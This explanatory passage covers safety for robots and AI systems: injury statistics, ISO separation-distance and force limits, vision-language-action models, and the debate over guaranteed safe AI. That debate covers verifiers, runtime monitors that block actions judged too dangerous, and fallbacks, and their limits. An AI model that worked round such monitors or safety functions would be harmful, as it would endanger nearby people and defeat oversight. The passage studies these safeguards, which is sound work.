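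Records of industrial robots mostly cover injuries to workers. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identifies 77 robot accidents in severe-injury reports to the US workplace safety regulator from 2015 to 2022. Fixed robots accounted for 54 of them, often with finger amputations or fractures to the head and torso. Mobile robots accounted for 23, mostly with leg and foot fractures. The reports are short and rarely describe how the robot chose its movements, so they can't be used to determine which of a planner's assumptions failed. They also don't include the hours people spent near robots, so they can't be used alone to calculate an accident rate.

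### What safety standards require

Standards for industrial robots limit what a robot may do near people and require the installer to check those limits. They don't cover whether the robot's plan is the best available. The 2025 edition of the main standard, ISO 10218, incorporated earlier guidance on collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people.

One method keeps people and moving robots apart. The robot must stop before a person can reach it, so the minimum separation is the sum of

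- the distance the person can walk while the robot reacts and stops
- the distance the robot travels before it starts to brake
- its braking distance
- margins for reach and for errors in measuring positions

The usual assumption is that people approach at 1.6 metres per second. Suppose an arm moving at 1 metre per second takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 to stop, covering 15 centimetres as it brakes. With 20 centimetres of margins, the separation is 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 metres. Somebody running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.2 metres in the same 0.4 seconds and could reach the arm before it stopped. This limit also depends on a model of people, but one simple enough for an inspector to check with a stopwatch and a tape measure.

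The other method permits contact but limits its force and pressure according to the body region. The guidance on collaborative robots, ISO/TS 15066, limits the force on the chest to 140 newtons for steady contact and 280 newtons for a brief impact. For the face, the steady limit is 65 newtons, and no impact is permitted. Installers measure the forces on the finished workstation, including the tool the robot holds, because a sharp tool can injure someone even when the arm moves gently.

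These rules apply whatever plan the robot is following. Separate safety functions monitor speed, force and distance, and slow or stop the robot when it reaches a limit, much as the bumper switch did on the STRANDS robots. A designer can then use a Pareto-optimal planner to balance speed and battery life without relying on its transition probabilities to prevent injuries. This works best where stopping is safe, and helps less with a robot carrying a patient or a car in fast traffic.

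### Robots without an explicit model

A planning theorem can describe little about a growing class of robots, those controlled by vision-language-action models. Such a model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. OpenVLA, which Kim, Pertsch and colleagues released in 2024, learned from about 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations. At each step it picks one of 256 values for each of seven quantities, such as the hand's motion along each axis and the opening of the gripper.

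In MDP terms, the OpenVLA network is only a policy. It comes with no list of states or transition probabilities, and because it learned by imitating demonstrations, it has no reward function either. Calling it Pareto-optimal would have no defined meaning until someone supplied the objectives, the class of policies and a model in which to compare those policies.

*SafeVLA* (2025) treats further training as a constrained MDP, with separate costs for unsafe events in a simulator, and reports far fewer such events afterwards. Like *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, it trains a network under bounds on average costs, so its guarantees are limited in the same way.

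Rollout bounds need no model of the robot, so they apply to such networks, but they cover only runs from the same distribution as the tests. After 299 trials of "put the cup on the tray" without a failure, a tester can rule out a 1% failure rate for that instruction, with those cups and that lighting. The bound doesn't apply if a user then types "put the knife in the drawer". Test results for these robots are hard to extend because users can give them new instructions, which is the robots' main attraction.

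### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that AI systems in general should come with a world model that describes how their actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the model. The proof may show that harm is improbable rather than impossible. Safe Explicable Planning has the same structure on a small scale, with the robot's model, the bound δ and a search that checks each policy.

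In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that a proof about symbols is only as good as the match between those symbols and the physical world. He argues that nobody has models of human bodies or societies accurate enough for strong guarantees, or can measure the starting conditions in enough detail. A certificate also can't show that the machine in front of a user is the one it describes, so somebody would have to keep inspecting the hardware.

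Dalrymple and colleagues partly anticipate this. They allow the model to be imperfect and to express its own uncertainty, as the interval models of Hahn and colleagues do. They also suggest monitoring the system in use and switching to a safe fallback when observations contradict the model. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, also from 2024, Bengio and colleagues go further and consider many hypotheses about the world at once. Before each action, a program searches for a hypothesis that is both plausible, given the data, and pessimistic about harm. The program blocks the action if it looks too dangerous under that hypothesis. They prove bounds on the probability of harm under the true hypothesis, provided that it is among those considered and had some probability from the start.

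Because of that condition, a narrower form of Dickson's objection still applies. The designer no longer has to know which hypothesis is true, but still has to include the true one. This seems achievable for a robot arm behind a light curtain, because the relevant facts are a few distances, speeds and stopping times. It looks much harder for a car among pedestrians, and harder still for a system that can affect people in ways nobody has listed.

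A fallback also needs its own guarantee. The STRANDS robots could almost always stop safely, but the fallback in Cruise's software was to pull over, and in October 2023 one of its cars did so with a pedestrian trapped underneath, dragging her along the road.
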